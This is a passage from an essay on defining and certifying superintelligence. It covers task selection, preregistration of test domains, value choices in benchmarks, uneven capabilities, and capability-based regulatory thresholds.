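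The objection applies equally to a claim of superintelligence. Increasing the number of experts from one to 20,000 makes it harder for the machine to win each task, but people making the claim can still leave out tasks they expect it to lose. Critics can likewise test only its known weaknesses.

Aguilera Briones recommends fixing a broad set of domains in advance and publicly declaring any later change. Aguilera Briones also recommends recording who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can revise it. When one laboratory writes the definition, chooses the tests and announces the result, outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check, even though a financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong.

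Advance registration would prevent a company from changing its list of tasks after seeing the results, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this is partly a choice about values, and criticise proposals for universal intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, for not examining the values they contain. We can't learn from more data about machines whether caring for a frightened patient belongs on the list, or how much it should count compared with proving theorems.

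### When a rough threshold is enough

The best defence of the DeepMind definition is that it doesn't have to be exact. If a machine did in a few months what whole research fields do in a decade, in medicine, engineering, law and nearly everything else, it would hardly matter whether the imaginary group had 10,000 experts or 50,000. Nobody would need to run the $2 trillion test either. Genewein and colleagues want to discuss how such a machine might come about, and a rough threshold is enough for that.

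The defence works less well for a machine with uneven abilities. Suppose it is far ahead of the expert group in 70 fields out of 100 and behind in 30. Even with such large leads, whether it is superintelligent depends on which fields count and how finely we divide them. Genewein and colleagues expect that progress may be uneven in this way. Current models look more like this machine than the one in the previous paragraph, because they can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, yet still misunderstand simple requests.

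A rough threshold is also a poor basis for a law that could send people to prison, because people will disagree about systems near the line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider "superintelligence" a more useful term than "AGI", since it describes systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. But they don't want policy to wait for a general threshold, and would instead watch for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully automated AI research. They point out that a system can threaten national security without being able to fold clothes. Regulators could also test for any of the three abilities without assembling 20,000 experts.
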